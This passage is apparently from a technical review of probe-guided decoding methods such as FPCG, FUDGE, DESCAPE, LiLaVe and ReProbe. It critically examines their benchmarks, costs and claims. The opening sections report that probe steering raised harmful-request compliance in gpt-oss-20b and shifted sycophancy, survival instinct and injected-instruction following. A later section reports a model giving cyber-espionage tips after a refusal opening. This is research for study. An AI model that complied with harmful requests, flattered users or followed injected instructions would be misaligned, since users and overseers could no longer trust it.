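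Kortukov and colleagues call the fifth behaviour "refusal", but its score measures compliance. Steering it up made gpt-oss-20b fulfil 43.3% of harmful requests, compared with 15.7% normally. The same probe can make a model safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the decoder keeps the sentence with the lowest or highest score. Steering down gave limited protection against injected instructions, which Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B still followed more than 70% of the time.

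The sycophancy result doesn't show that the model's judgement improved. The test contains no posts by people who were in the right, so a model that blamed every poster would have a sycophancy rate of zero. According to *ELEPHANT* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the posts, language models cleared 44% of the posters at fault on average, so there is a real bias to correct. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses another part of the benchmark, which pairs posts by people the community cleared with the same conflicts told by the other side. Running FPCG on those pairs would show whether the steered model can still tell who was at fault.

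### The claim of almost no quality loss

Kortukov and colleagues say that FPCG steers with almost no loss of output quality. They measure quality partly by how many responses they had to discard for having the wrong format, such as a sycophancy response that contained neither verdict. They discarded no responses without steering and at most 3% in 45 of the 48 steered cases. The exceptions were DeepSeek-8B on sycophancy, with 8% discarded when steering down and 15% when steering up, and gpt-oss-20b steered towards wealth seeking, with 18%.

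These losses are too small to explain the steering effects. If the reported rates cover only the remaining responses, counting every discarded response against the method would give DeepSeek-8B a sycophancy rate of 21% when steered down and 80% when steered up, both still well away from 69.7%. But making 15% of responses unusable does lower quality, and the method's strongest sycophancy result is one of the cases affected.

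The other measure is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each token of a text. For DeepSeek-8B, FPCG raised perplexity in one of 12 cases (six behaviours in two directions), while activation steering raised it in nine. FPCG's advantage in fluency follows largely from its design, because every sentence it keeps is an ordinary sample from the unaltered model and is unlikely to contain very low-probability tokens.

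A response can be unusual as a whole even if each of its sentences is ordinary. The best-of-N formula gives a KL divergence of 1.40 for one choice among ten candidates, and the divergences of successive choices add up. Over 40 sentences, FPCG can therefore diverge from the model's own distribution by up to 56, compared with at most 1.40 for choosing once among ten complete responses, though both methods generate about the same amount of text. Repeated selection can steer much further, but the probe's errors can also accumulate, as they may have in ThoughtProbe's deeper trees. Neither quality measure would detect reasoning that is fluent and well formatted but one-sided. Kortukov and colleagues also didn't test whether steered models became worse at other tasks.

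### Comparison with activation steering

The steering vector was the difference between the average activations of final answers with the behaviour and those without it. ThoughtProbe's steering baseline also used a difference between average activations. Kortukov and colleagues tried the vector at several strengths and, for the main comparison, chose the strongest setting that spoiled fewer than 10% of responses.

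With DeepSeek-8B, FPCG was stronger on myopic reward, survival instinct and prompt injection, about equal on wealth seeking, and slightly weaker on refusal and sycophancy, although the paper's appendix describes it as better on all six. The 10% limit applied only to activation steering, and FPCG's result for increasing sycophancy would not have met it.

With Qwen3-14B, FPCG did better than activation steering on every behaviour except survival instinct. With gpt-oss-20b, activation steering was stronger on three of the six behaviours, but it ruined almost all of the responses on the other three, where FPCG still had some effect. With QwQ-32B, activation steering was usually stronger, though it failed on survival instinct, where FPCG worked.

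Some of those failures may come from steering too strongly. Kortukov and colleagues scaled the vector to the length of the average activation and tried multipliers in steps of 0.5, so even the smallest vector they added was half as long as the average activation. Smaller ones might have worked without breaking the text. Taking the vector from final answers may also have made activation steering less effective, given what Ye and colleagues found. It is hard to say by how much, because their weakest vectors came from answers without the prompts. Averaging over both prompts and answers gave a success rate of 42.6%, not far below their best result with ordinary prompts.

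FPCG also differs from the baseline in two ways. It selects among texts instead of altering activations, and it uses a predictor of future behaviour instead of features of past behaviour. Selecting sentences with the probe trained on final answers would show how much the prediction features contribute, and steering with a vector built from unfinished reasoning would show whether they also help activation steering. Kortukov and colleagues report neither test, so their results support FPCG as a decoding method more strongly than they support the claim that prediction features are a better target for steering in general.

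Simply adding the probe's weights to the activations might not work well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why reading and changing can require different directions. Under simple assumptions, the best linear probe has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. Suppose that the classes differ by 1 on each of two numbers, but the within-class variance is 1 for the first number and 9 for the second, with no correlation between them. The best probe has weights of 1 and 1/9, because the second number is a noisy guide. The difference of averages is (1, 1), and changing an activation along it moves both numbers in the way that the classes actually differ.

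Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between these two extremes on truthfulness and sentiment in three models, while holding the side effects on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was. FPCG avoids this conflict because it only reads the activations.

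Kortukov and colleagues also omit two simpler baselines. The first is prompting the model to behave differently, which requires no labels and hardly any extra computation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting beat every steering method tested on two Gemma models. The second is generating ten complete responses and returning one with the desired behaviour. The final answer shows which option the model chose or whether it complied, so a program or judge can check the behaviour without having to predict it. FPCG should have an advantage on prompts where all ten responses would turn out the same way, but Kortukov and colleagues don't show how often it changes the outcome on such prompts.

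### What it costs

Fitting the probe takes seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor, but producing its labels takes much longer. With 100 prompts, ten responses to each, ten completions per sentence and, say, 40 sentences per response, the model must generate 400,000 completions. Labelling took 6 to 24 hours per behaviour for DeepSeek-8B on one A100, a data-centre GPU, and 4 to 40 hours for QwQ-32B on four A100s. Each new model or behaviour requires new labels.

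FPCG generates about ten times as much text as ordinary decoding because it writes ten candidates for each sentence. The model can write them in parallel, but each step has to wait for the longest to finish. Generating ten responses to each of 100 prompts with DeepSeek-8B took 2 to 32 hours on one A100, compared with 2 to 20 hours for activation steering.

More candidates generally steered more strongly, but Kortukov and colleagues found that even two per sentence could change the behaviour considerably. This fits the calculation above, whose assumptions imply that choosing the better of two sentences raises q by 0.56 × r × s. That is more than a third of the effect of choosing from ten, and it requires generating a fifth as much text.

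FPCG could also choose better among the same candidates with a more accurate predictor, such as one that reads more than one activation per sentence. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) found that probes predicted reasoning models' behaviour poorly from the last token alone, but reached AUCs of 0.785 to 0.974 when they pooled activations over many tokens. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) fine-tuned a whole copy of a reasoning model to forecast, from a single response, how often the original would repeat its answer, with labels that came from rerunning the model, as in FPCG. The forecasts were more accurate than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same responses as text. Training only the small output network on a frozen copy worked less well, so a simple probe probably misses some of the available information. But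 using the fine-tuned forecaster in FPCG would mean running a second full-sized model on every candidate sentence.

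## Scoring the next token

Future Probe Controlled Generation compares whole sentences, and ThoughtProbe compares segments of 20 tokens. A decoder can also steer at every token, but this requires many more scores per answer.

### The rule behind FUDGE

The standard rule for this comes from *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021). Let x be the text so far, v a candidate for the next token, and a an attribute that the finished text should have, such as formality. By Bayes' rule,

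P(v | x, a) = P(v | x) · P(a | x, v) / P(a | x)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so

P(v | x, a) ∝ P(v | x) · P(a | x, v)

The first factor is the model's ordinary probability for the token. The second is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if it continues with v, which a separately trained predictor estimates. The decoder multiplies the two and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose a letter has reached the word "We", and the model can continue in only three ways:

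| Next token | Ordinary probability | Chance of a formal letter | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "want" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| "need" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| "request" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

The products add up to 0.40, which is P(a | x), the chance of a formal letter without guidance. If the predictor were exact, applying the rule at every token would give the same distribution of texts as sampling complete letters and discarding the informal ones.

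To train the predictor, Yang and Klein gave every prefix of each training text the label of the full text. The predictor therefore learns to predict the label an unfinished text will have once complete. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) points out that this rules out off-the-shelf classifiers, which judge only the text written so far.

In Yang and Klein's hardest test, a model got the first line of each of 154 Shakespeare couplets and had to write a second line that rhymed, followed the metre and ended a sentence. GPT2-Medium alone never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE 44%. To rhyme with "fear", FUDGE wrote "That's pretty clear", where "pretty" moves "clear" to the tenth syllable.

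FUDGE's predictors were small networks that read the text itself. PPLM, an older method in the same test, used small predictors on GPT-2's top hidden layer to alter the model's activations, and it never succeeded. Its predictors of metre and rhyme were very poor, and Yang and Klein suspect that the last layer does not hold this information in an easily readable form.

### The cost of reading every candidate

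An ordinary probe needs a forward pass of the language model for each candidate token. Yang and Klein scored the 200 most probable tokens at each step, which was feasible only because their predictors were much smaller than the generator.

Decoders that score tokens with a reward model have the same problem. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted about 600 reward-model calls for a 60-token summary with ten candidates per token. Generating 100 summaries took about 30 minutes, compared with 2 minutes without guidance. Their reward model, FaRMA, cut this to 5 minutes. It takes only the text so far as input and scores every next token at once, much as a language model outputs logits. A linear probe could do the same with a separate set of weights for each token, but the probe would then be as large as the unembedding.

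### DESCAPE: one activation, many candidate tokens

DESCAPE, the factual decoding method in *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), needs less computation because the language model runs once and only a small network processes each candidate. This network takes the current activation h and the candidate's embedding e(v), joined end to end, and outputs a score. The embedding is the fixed vector that the model looks up for a token before the first layer.

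The network has to be nonlinear. A linear probe on the joined vector would compute

w₁·h + w₂·e(v) + b

After a given text, w₁·h is the same for every candidate, so their order would depend only on the candidates' embeddings. Such a probe would rank "Finland" and "Estonia" in the same order whatever the question. DESCAPE's network has two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and about 2.1 million parameters for Llama-3.1-8B.

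Its training labels don't record whether a token is true. They measure how much the token's probability depends on a block of seven consecutive layers. Ryu and colleagues ran the model normally and again with the outputs of the feed-forward parts in that block set to zero, and took the difference

δ(v) = log p(v) − log p_zeroed(v)

Ryu and colleagues chose the block of layers by testing five overlapping blocks on trivia questions that the model answers correctly, then keeping the one with the highest average δ for the answers. They kept layers 12–18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 20–26 in Mistral-7B. Names and numbers had a high δ, while function words had a δ near zero. Within answers that a judge model marked as wrong, hallucinated tokens had an extremely high δ more often than other tokens did. They therefore treat a moderate δ as a sign of factual recall and a very high δ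 as a warning of hallucination.

Computing δ directly requires a second pass at every step, so they trained the probe to predict it. The training data came from the model's answers to 1,000 prompts for Llama and 3,000 for the other two models, with the ten most probable tokens at each step as examples. During decoding, a candidate's score is

log p(v) − 0.5 · max(0, δ̂ − 3) + bonus

where δ̂ is the probe's prediction and the bonus is 0.3 if δ̂ is at least 0.5 and below 3. A beam search adds up these scores over five texts, with 12 candidates for each.

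One test question is which Northern European country has had the best results in the PISA school tests since 2015. Llama with greedy decoding answers Finland, while DESCAPE gives the correct answer, Estonia. Suppose the model gave "Finland" a probability of 0.40 and "Estonia" 0.30, and the probe predicted values of 3.7 for Finland and 1.8 for Estonia. Finland's score would be −0.92 − 0.35 = −1.27 and Estonia's −1.20 + 0.30 = −0.90, so Estonia would rank above Finland.

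### How much the probe adds

The table shows results for greedy decoding, ordinary beam search and DESCAPE, in that order. The TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. FActScore measures the share of correct facts in short biographies, and FreshQA tests knowledge that may be out of date. The last two benchmarks require an exact match with a short answer.

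| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 44.4, 44.9, 48.5 | 41.6, 42.6, 43.4 | 39.7, 41.5, 42.2 |
| FActScore | 47.1, 44.9, 67.2 | 47.0, 48.2, 47.9 | 40.7, 41.4, 40.8 |
| FreshQA (relaxed) | 33.0, 33.8, 33.2 | 33.3, 32.8, 34.8 | 29.8, 33.7, 31.3 |
| NQ | 10.1, 7.7, 1.8 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 11.1, 8.0, 8.0 |
| TriviaQA | 35.7, 53.6, 39.8 | 35.2, 41.2, 41.2 | 48.1, 48.4, 49.6 |

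Beam search is a fairer baseline than greedy decoding because, like DESCAPE, it keeps several texts. DESCAPE beats it on TruthfulQA with all three models, but by less than a point with two of them. With Llama, DESCAPE gave slightly fewer truthful answers than greedy decoding (62.0% versus 62.9%), and its gain came from more informative answers. DESCAPE's very low NQ score with Llama is mostly due to format, since its answers averaged 44 tokens and greedy ones averaged 12. When any response containing the correct answer counts, the three methods score 75.4%, 77.3% and 75.8%.

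The probe may account for only a small part of the 20-point gain on FActScore with Llama. In a pilot on 100 prompts, DESCAPE's beam search scored 57.8 with both probe terms switched off and 61.6 with them on. On TruthfulQA, the same comparison gave 43.6 with the terms off and 52.8 with them on, though a second run of the full method scored only 48.2.

A high δ is also probably not much of a warning sign. Ryu and colleagues tried setting the thresholds from the probe's own predictions, so that the method could be used on new models without labelled data. For Llama, this gave a bonus to tokens with δ between 3.1 and 7.4, all of which the standard setting penalises, but the TruthfulQA score changed by only half a point.

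The method is fast, taking 27.5 milliseconds per token compared with 25.0 for greedy decoding. Much of this speed comes from ending the search once a finished text scores higher than all the unfinished ones. Without that rule, DESCAPE took 56.1 milliseconds per token in the pilot.

### Reading only the first token

*The First to Know* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a much simpler system for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It applies a linear probe once per reply. The probe is trained on the logits for the reply's first token, 32,000 numbers in the case of the open model LLaVA. If the probe flags a question as harmful, unanswerable or deceptive, the decoder replaces the first token with a prepared opening, such as "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because", and the model continues from there. The system needs no candidates and adds almost no computation.

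LLaVA-7B complied with 70.8% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, while the probe missed only 7.0%. But the requests were easy to recognise from their wording, and many contained phrases such as "without leaving a trace". A linear classifier that used only text embeddings from CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, was 89.8% accurate, compared with 90.1% for the probe.

Probes on the logits for the next few tokens did worse than probes on the first token's logits. However, the opening doesn't determine the rest of the reply. In one example, another model, InstructBLIP, began with the prepared refusal and then gave tips for cyber espionage.

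### Why finished texts are poor training for unfinished ones

FUDGE trains its predictor on unfinished texts, but some decoders reuse a reward model trained only on finished ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that Bradley–Terry training on finished texts puts no constraint on the scores of unfinished ones. A reward model could fit every training comparison and still score all unfinished texts zero, and guidance would then do nothing until the last token. Real networks carry over something from finished texts to unfinished ones, and how well guidance works in practice depends on how much they carry over.

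To find out, Rashid and colleagues compared ARGS, an existing method that uses an ordinary reward model, with PARGS, their own version, which uses a reward model trained on unfinished texts. Each unfinished text got the same label as the full text it came from. A separate reward model scored the outputs. On summaries by GPT-2 Large with greedy decoding, ARGS had an average reward of 1.57 and PARGS 2.06, with standard errors of about 0.2. On dialogue with Llama-2-7B, both scored −0.97, so training on unfinished texts helped only with the summaries. Best-of-ten, which scores only finished answers, reached 2.2 on the summaries, about the same as PARGS, and 0.17 on the dialogue, far above both methods.

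Even a scorer trained on unfinished texts may predict the wrong quantity. In an example from the 2025 paper on FaRMA, one beginning leads to an answer worth 6 half the time and −6 the other half, while another beginning always leads to an answer worth 4. A scorer that predicts the average gives the first beginning 0 and the second 4, so it prefers the second, although the best answer starts with the first. The paper treats this as a flaw and trains FaRMA to give each beginning the score of its best continuation.

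The better target depends on how decoding continues. If the model writes the rest without guidance, 4 is the better choice. If later steps can reliably avoid the −6, the first beginning is better. FUDGE's rule needs the average because P(a | x, v) is the probability of a when the model continues without guidance. FaRMA had a higher average reward than PARGS on summaries (2.05 against 1.56), but the two reward models also differ in design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the target.

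DESCAPE avoids the problem because δ describes only the next token. This also means its probe can't favor a token for what it makes possible later, the way FUDGE did with "pretty".

### What guided beam search needs from a classifier

A classifier can accurately predict how a sequence will turn out and still fail to change the output if the generator gives another token a much higher probability. Laabid and Garg (2026), in *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning*, calculate how much higher the classifier must score a token to overcome this. Their generator writes chemical reactions as strings of tokens, and their classifier predicts from the unfinished string whether the reaction will be of the wanted type. The classifier is a small transformer rather than a linear probe, but the mathematics applies to any scorer that outputs a probability at each step.

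The search adds λ times the logarithm of the classifier's probability c to the generator's log-probability. For a wanted token v* to overtake the generator's favourite v̂, we need

λ · log[c(v*) / c(v̂)] > log[P(v̂) / P(v*)]

If the generator gives v̂ a probability of 0.60 and v* 0.03, the ratio on the right is 20. The classifier must then score v* more than 20 times as high as v̂ when λ = 1, or more than 4.5 times when λ = 2. Laabid and Garg call this condition necessary at every step of a beam search. It is necessary for greedy decoding, but a beam search keeps several texts and can retain v* even when it ranks second.

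Their theorem concerns a text r* that has the desired property but that unguided beam search drops. It assumes that the classifier assigns a probability of at least c₁ to every prefix of r*, and at most c₂ < c₁ to any prefix that has diverged from r* and belongs to a text without the property. Some finite λ then guarantees that guided search returns at least one text with the property, though not necessarily r*.

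The proof compares r* with a competitor that lacks the property. From the split onwards, each token improves r*'s position by at least λ · log(c₁/c₂). If the competitor leads by G in ordinary log-probability after d such tokens, r* catches up when

λ ≥ G / [d · log(c₁/c₂)]

With c₁ = 0.85 and c₂ = 0.17, overcoming a lead of 6 after eight tokens requires a λ of 0.47, but overcoming a lead of 3 at the first differing token requires 1.9. Since λ has to be large enough at every step, the first differing token may well determine how large λ must be.

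The assumptions are hard to meet early in a text, when most beginnings can still lead to texts with or without the property. If 30% of the continuations have it, an accurate predictor outputs 0.3, so even the exact predictor in FUDGE's rule would violate a c₁ of 0.85. Laabid and Garg estimate c₁ ≈ 0.85 from the classifier's average probability for strings that were at least 95% complete, so the estimate may not hold for less complete ones.

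They also argue that cross-entropy training rarely produces a large enough preference, because it needs about ten examples of a rare combination of token and reaction type for each beginning. They therefore add a loss that pushes the correct token's combined score at least 1 above the score of the generator's most probable alternative. With this classifier, a program that searches for multi-step synthesis routes found routes for 78.4% of 190 target molecules, up from 16.8% without guidance. However, the classifier was given the reaction type that a known route used at each step. When the search program was given the same information without token-level guidance, it found routes for 76%, so most of the improvement seems to come from that information.

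## LiLaVe and ReProbe: larger readers of the same activations

A linear probe can't learn some patterns. Suppose answers are right when two numbers in the activation are both high or both low, and wrong when only one is high. If high is 1 and low is 0, any weighted sum gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same total score as (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the two wrong cases can't both score below the two right ones. A decision tree or a small neural network can learn this pattern, but its extra flexibility also makes it more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

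### LiLaVe's boosted trees

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues introduced LiLaVe in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (2025). It uses boosted decision trees to estimate whether a finished answer is correct. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single numbers in an activation, such as whether the 812th is above 0.3, and the results determine how much the tree adds to the score. Boosting builds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees score activations from several layers and the last 16 tokens, and LiLaVe averages the scores. SWIFT also combines many tokens, but it learns how much weight to give each one.

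Trees do not necessarily improve on logistic regression. If correctness is a direction spread over thousands of activations, a linear probe needs one weight per activation, while trees that split on one activation at a time need many splits to approximate it. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) compared logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network with two hidden layers, using language models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The classifiers took as input one number per attention head, measuring how widely the head spread its attention, rather than hidden states. The choice of classifier changed the AUC by a few points at most.

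### Spending more only on doubtful answers

Besides best-of-N, LiLaVe can weight a majority vote by adding up the scores of answers that agree, as ThoughtProbe does with its branches.

Its other two uses begin with a single answer. In conditional majority voting, the model samples more answers only if the first scores below a threshold. In conditional self-correction, the system asks the model to revise a low-scoring answer. Piotrowski and colleagues report that these strategies improved accuracy and efficiency on reasoning tasks.

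In a made-up example, a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and the threshold flags 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones, or 28.5% of all answers. If the model writes 15 more answers for each flagged question, it writes 5.3 per question on average, about a third of the 16 it would write to vote on every question. But the 40% of wrong answers that the threshold doesn't flag stay wrong, so accuracy can't exceed 88%.

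For self-correction, suppose asking the model to revise fixes 20% of its wrong answers and makes 10% of its right ones wrong. Asking every time would lower accuracy from 70% to 69%, while asking only about flagged answers would raise it to 72.6% and would require 0.285 extra answers per question.

Both conditional strategies compare scores across questions, so they benefit from a verifier that can identify hard questions, unlike best-of-N. For the same reason, an AUC computed over many questions is a sensible measure for them.

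### How ReProbe scores a step

LiLaVe judges finished answers. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, present a small transformer that reads a frozen model's internal states and estimates whether each reasoning step is correct. One version takes hidden states as input. Another takes attention weights over the five preceding tokens and the logits of the most probable next tokens. The probe then works as follows:

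1. A linear layer reduces each token's features to 512 numbers.
2. One transformer layer combines information from the tokens within the step.
3. The probe averages the resulting vectors over the step.
4. A network with one hidden layer turns the average into a probability.

Ni and colleagues say their probe has fewer than 10 million parameters. They describe the hidden-state version as using all layers, but joining the hidden states from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B end to end would require about 75 million weights in the first step alone. The probe presumably combines or drops some layers first.

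For training, the model wrote three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems from PRM800K, which several of the competing process reward models also use. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model itself then labelled every step. Ni and colleagues call the second option self-supervised and conclude that it needs no verifiable final answers, but the labelling model also received the reference answer, so the method still depends on problems with known solutions. The paper gives the cost of DeepSeek-R1's labels as about $200 in one place and more than $2,000 in another.

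### Finding wrong steps

The first test was to find incorrect steps in mathematics, planning and general-knowledge problems. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the test labels, which agreed with human labels on 87% to 99% of steps, depending on the dataset. The measure is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the scorer flags. A random scorer's PR-AUC is roughly the share of steps that are wrong, so the same value is more impressive where errors are rare. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B.

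| Scorer | Mathematics | Planning and general knowledge | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Model's own probability for the step | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 0.281 | 0.426 | 0.371 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800k | 0.500 | 0.594 | 0.559 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| ReProbe, attention and logits, own labels | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
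| ReProbe, hidden states, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, own labels | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

ReProbe nearly matches the best large process reward models on mathematics and beats them on other tasks. The hidden-state version scored higher when trained on Qwen3-8B's own labels than when trained on DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1 also graded the test, so the higher score can't come from imitating the grader's labels.

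The results for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, are weaker. Ni and colleagues tested only the attention-and-logit version on this model, with training labels from Qwen3-8B. That version averaged 0.300 on mathematics, behind three of the large reward models, the best of which reached 0.373. On the other datasets, it effectively tied with the best reward model, scoring 0.538 against 0.535.

### Choosing among whole solutions

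For best-of-N, Qwen3-8B generated ten solutions for each mathematics or general-knowledge question and five for each planning problem. The next table compares one version of ReProbe with one of the strongest reward models and also includes the results for beam search. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | One answer | Best-of-N, reward model | Best-of-N, ReProbe | Beam search, reward model | Beam search, ReProbe |
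|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 89.8 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 95.6 | 97.3 | 96.1 | 80.4 | 98.8 |
| ProofNet (university proofs) | 74.1 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Trip planning | 8.1 | 5.9 | 15.0 | 13.1 | 13.4 |
| Calendar scheduling | 23.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| StrategyQA | 86.8 | 87.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| ScienceQA | 92.7 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 91.2 | 96.7 |

(The reward model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800k, and this ReProbe reads hidden states and learned from DeepSeek-R1's labels.)

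In best-of-N, ReProbe's advantage is small. With meeting planning included, its four versions average 61.9% to 62.8%, compared with 61.5% for the best reward models and 59.8% for a single answer. Coverage is 72.1%, so the best version closes only about a quarter of the gap between a single answer and coverage. Ni and colleagues write that ReProbe was best on every dataset except MATH, but this is true only if ties count and the best of the four versions is chosen for each dataset. They also point out that Qwen3-8B with ReProbe beat a single answer from Qwen3-14B on several datasets, but the larger model's single answer was better on average, at 67.3%.

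With Phi-4, using ReProbe to select answers raised accuracy on MATH from 90.5% to 95.9%, but accuracy on StrategyQA and ScienceQA was exactly the same as with a single answer. The best reward model on those two datasets raised accuracy by about 2 points on each.

Ni and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode. ReProbe averaged 60.6% across five datasets, compared with 52.8% for a single answer and 63.0% for the best reward model. Choosing the answer to which Qwen3 assigned the highest probability also averaged 60.6% and required no training.

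### Beam search

The search kept five partial solutions and sampled five continuations of each, so ReProbe scored 25 candidates at every step. It did much better here, with the version in the table averaging 76.6% over the seven datasets, against 71.6% and 70.7% for the two reward models tested. But the four versions of ReProbe varied widely, and the weakest averaged 70.0%.

Much of the gain over best-of-N comes from the search. On ProofNet, both scorers in the table reach about 95% with beam search but barely improve on a single answer with best-of-N. On MATH, beam search with any of the six scorers scored below the 92.4% for a single answer. If the beam-search and single-answer tests used the same problems, the extra computation made the answers worse.

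ReProbe took 13 to 14 seconds to score 500 MATH solutions, compared with 34 and 37 seconds for the two strongest reward models and four to six minutes for the other large ones. Despite an 800-fold difference in parameters, it was less than three times as fast as the two strongest models. *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, one of the universities involved, describes the results as a speed-up of 2.6 to 25 times in beam search. The measurement excluded the time needed to generate the text, so a complete search would speed up by less.

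### From mathematics to planning and general knowledge

ReProbe and the reward models were all trained only on math problems. The hidden-state version of ReProbe with its own labels still had a higher PR-AUC than the best reward model on trip planning (0.799 against 0.730), meeting planning (0.819 against 0.768) and calendar scheduling (0.785 against 0.745). On general knowledge, its lead was smaller on ScienceQA (0.553 against 0.518), and it scored slightly below the best reward model on StrategyQA (0.381 against 0.390).

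Artem Shelmanov, who helped lead the project, told MBZUAI that ReProbe transfers to other subjects because "confidence is something that is more or less universal across domains." A reward model trained on mathematics may learn what good mathematical text looks like, while signs of hesitation inside the generator might be similar in any subject. The test results only partly support this explanation. The simplest measure of confidence, the model's own probability for a step, was barely better than chance outside mathematics, so ReProbe must detect more than this probability.

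A linear probe did not transfer as well as the transformer. When Ni and colleagues replaced the transformer with a linear layer, using hidden states from the same model, PR-AUC fell by 0.070 on mathematics and 0.157 on the other datasets. On calendar scheduling, PR-AUC fell from 0.789 to 0.367, below the 0.486 of a random scorer, so the probe tended to rank wrong steps as safer than right ones. The probe was no better than chance on meeting planning, but it was slightly better than the transformer on StrategyQA and ScienceQA.

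Step scores that transfer to a new task also don't guarantee better answers. On meeting planning, where ReProbe had its highest PR-AUC, selecting among five candidate plans raised accuracy from 5.5% to at most 7.0%, because only 16% of the problems had a correct candidate.

### Where large reward models stay ahead

The largest process reward models do best on mathematics, the subject they were built for. With Qwen3-8B, the best one outscored the best ReProbe by about 0.03 on MATH and GSM8K and by 0.05 on ProofNet. The gap was widest with Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, where Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B detected wrong steps on GSM8K with a PR-AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.535 for ReProbe. That probe was trained on a third as many solutions as the main version, with training texts cut off at 1,024 tokens, which may explain some of the difference.

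*HSRM* shows a similar pattern in best-of-8. Its reader, a transformer with about 2 million parameters, nearly matched the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on GSM8K. The reward model did better on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and especially AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students.

A system can also use ReProbe together with a reward model. Ni and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the scores of ReProbe and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800k. The combination reached a PR-AUC of 0.613 on MATH, compared with 0.529 and 0.586 for the two alone. In another test, the reward model scored only the steps that ReProbe flagged as doubtful, which avoided 56% of the reward model's evaluations on MATH without lowering the PR-AUC. LiLaVe saves computation in a similar way, by sampling more answers only after a low score.

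### How much the extra layers add

The full ReProbe and the linear probe it was compared with differed in both architecture and training labels. ReProbe is a transformer trained on one label per step, while the linear probe was trained to label every token. Ni and colleagues also trained a transformer on token labels, which helps separate the two effects. Averaged over the eight datasets, the full ReProbe outscored this transformer by 0.060 and the linear probe by 0.124. So about half of the linear probe's deficit came from the labels rather than the architecture. With token labels, the linear probe was better on GSM8K, ProofNet and both general-knowledge datasets, and the transformer was better on MATH and the three planning tasks.

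A larger reader can also do worse. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used activations from the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would solve a problem it had not yet started. They compared linear probes with small neural networks in 15 combinations of model, task and decoding method. The linear probe had the higher AUC in 11, the same AUC in one and a lower AUC in three. It was furthest behind, at 0.64 to 0.76, for gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning setting, where failures were rare. It was furthest ahead, at 0.91 to 0.56, on programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. These probes can't choose among answers to the same question, because the answers share a prompt and so get the same score.

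*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found a far larger gap on a different task, predicting which option DeepSeek-R1 would choose in a multiple-choice test. A linear probe was 31.85% accurate, while an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, was 87.98% accurate. The attention probe reached only 28.24% when trained on random labels, so flexibility alone does not explain its accuracy. But both probes used the same training settings, which may have suited one better than the other. Predicting which option a model will choose is also different from predicting whether that option is correct.

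*HSRM* suggests that a reader's input matters more than its size when predicting correctness. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a reader that saw only the last hidden state reached 86.1% accuracy in best-of-8. Reading every step raised this to 86.3%, and raised the within-question AUC from 0.691 to 0.714. A reader of similar size that saw only the text reached 82.2%, with an AUC of 0.519. It had to learn to process text from 500 problems, so its result tells us little about how a pretrained text model would do. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, shrinking the hidden-state reader from 2.1 million to 0.4 million parameters changed accuracy by less than 2 points. But even the smallest version was nonlinear, so the test doesn't show whether a linear probe would have been enough.

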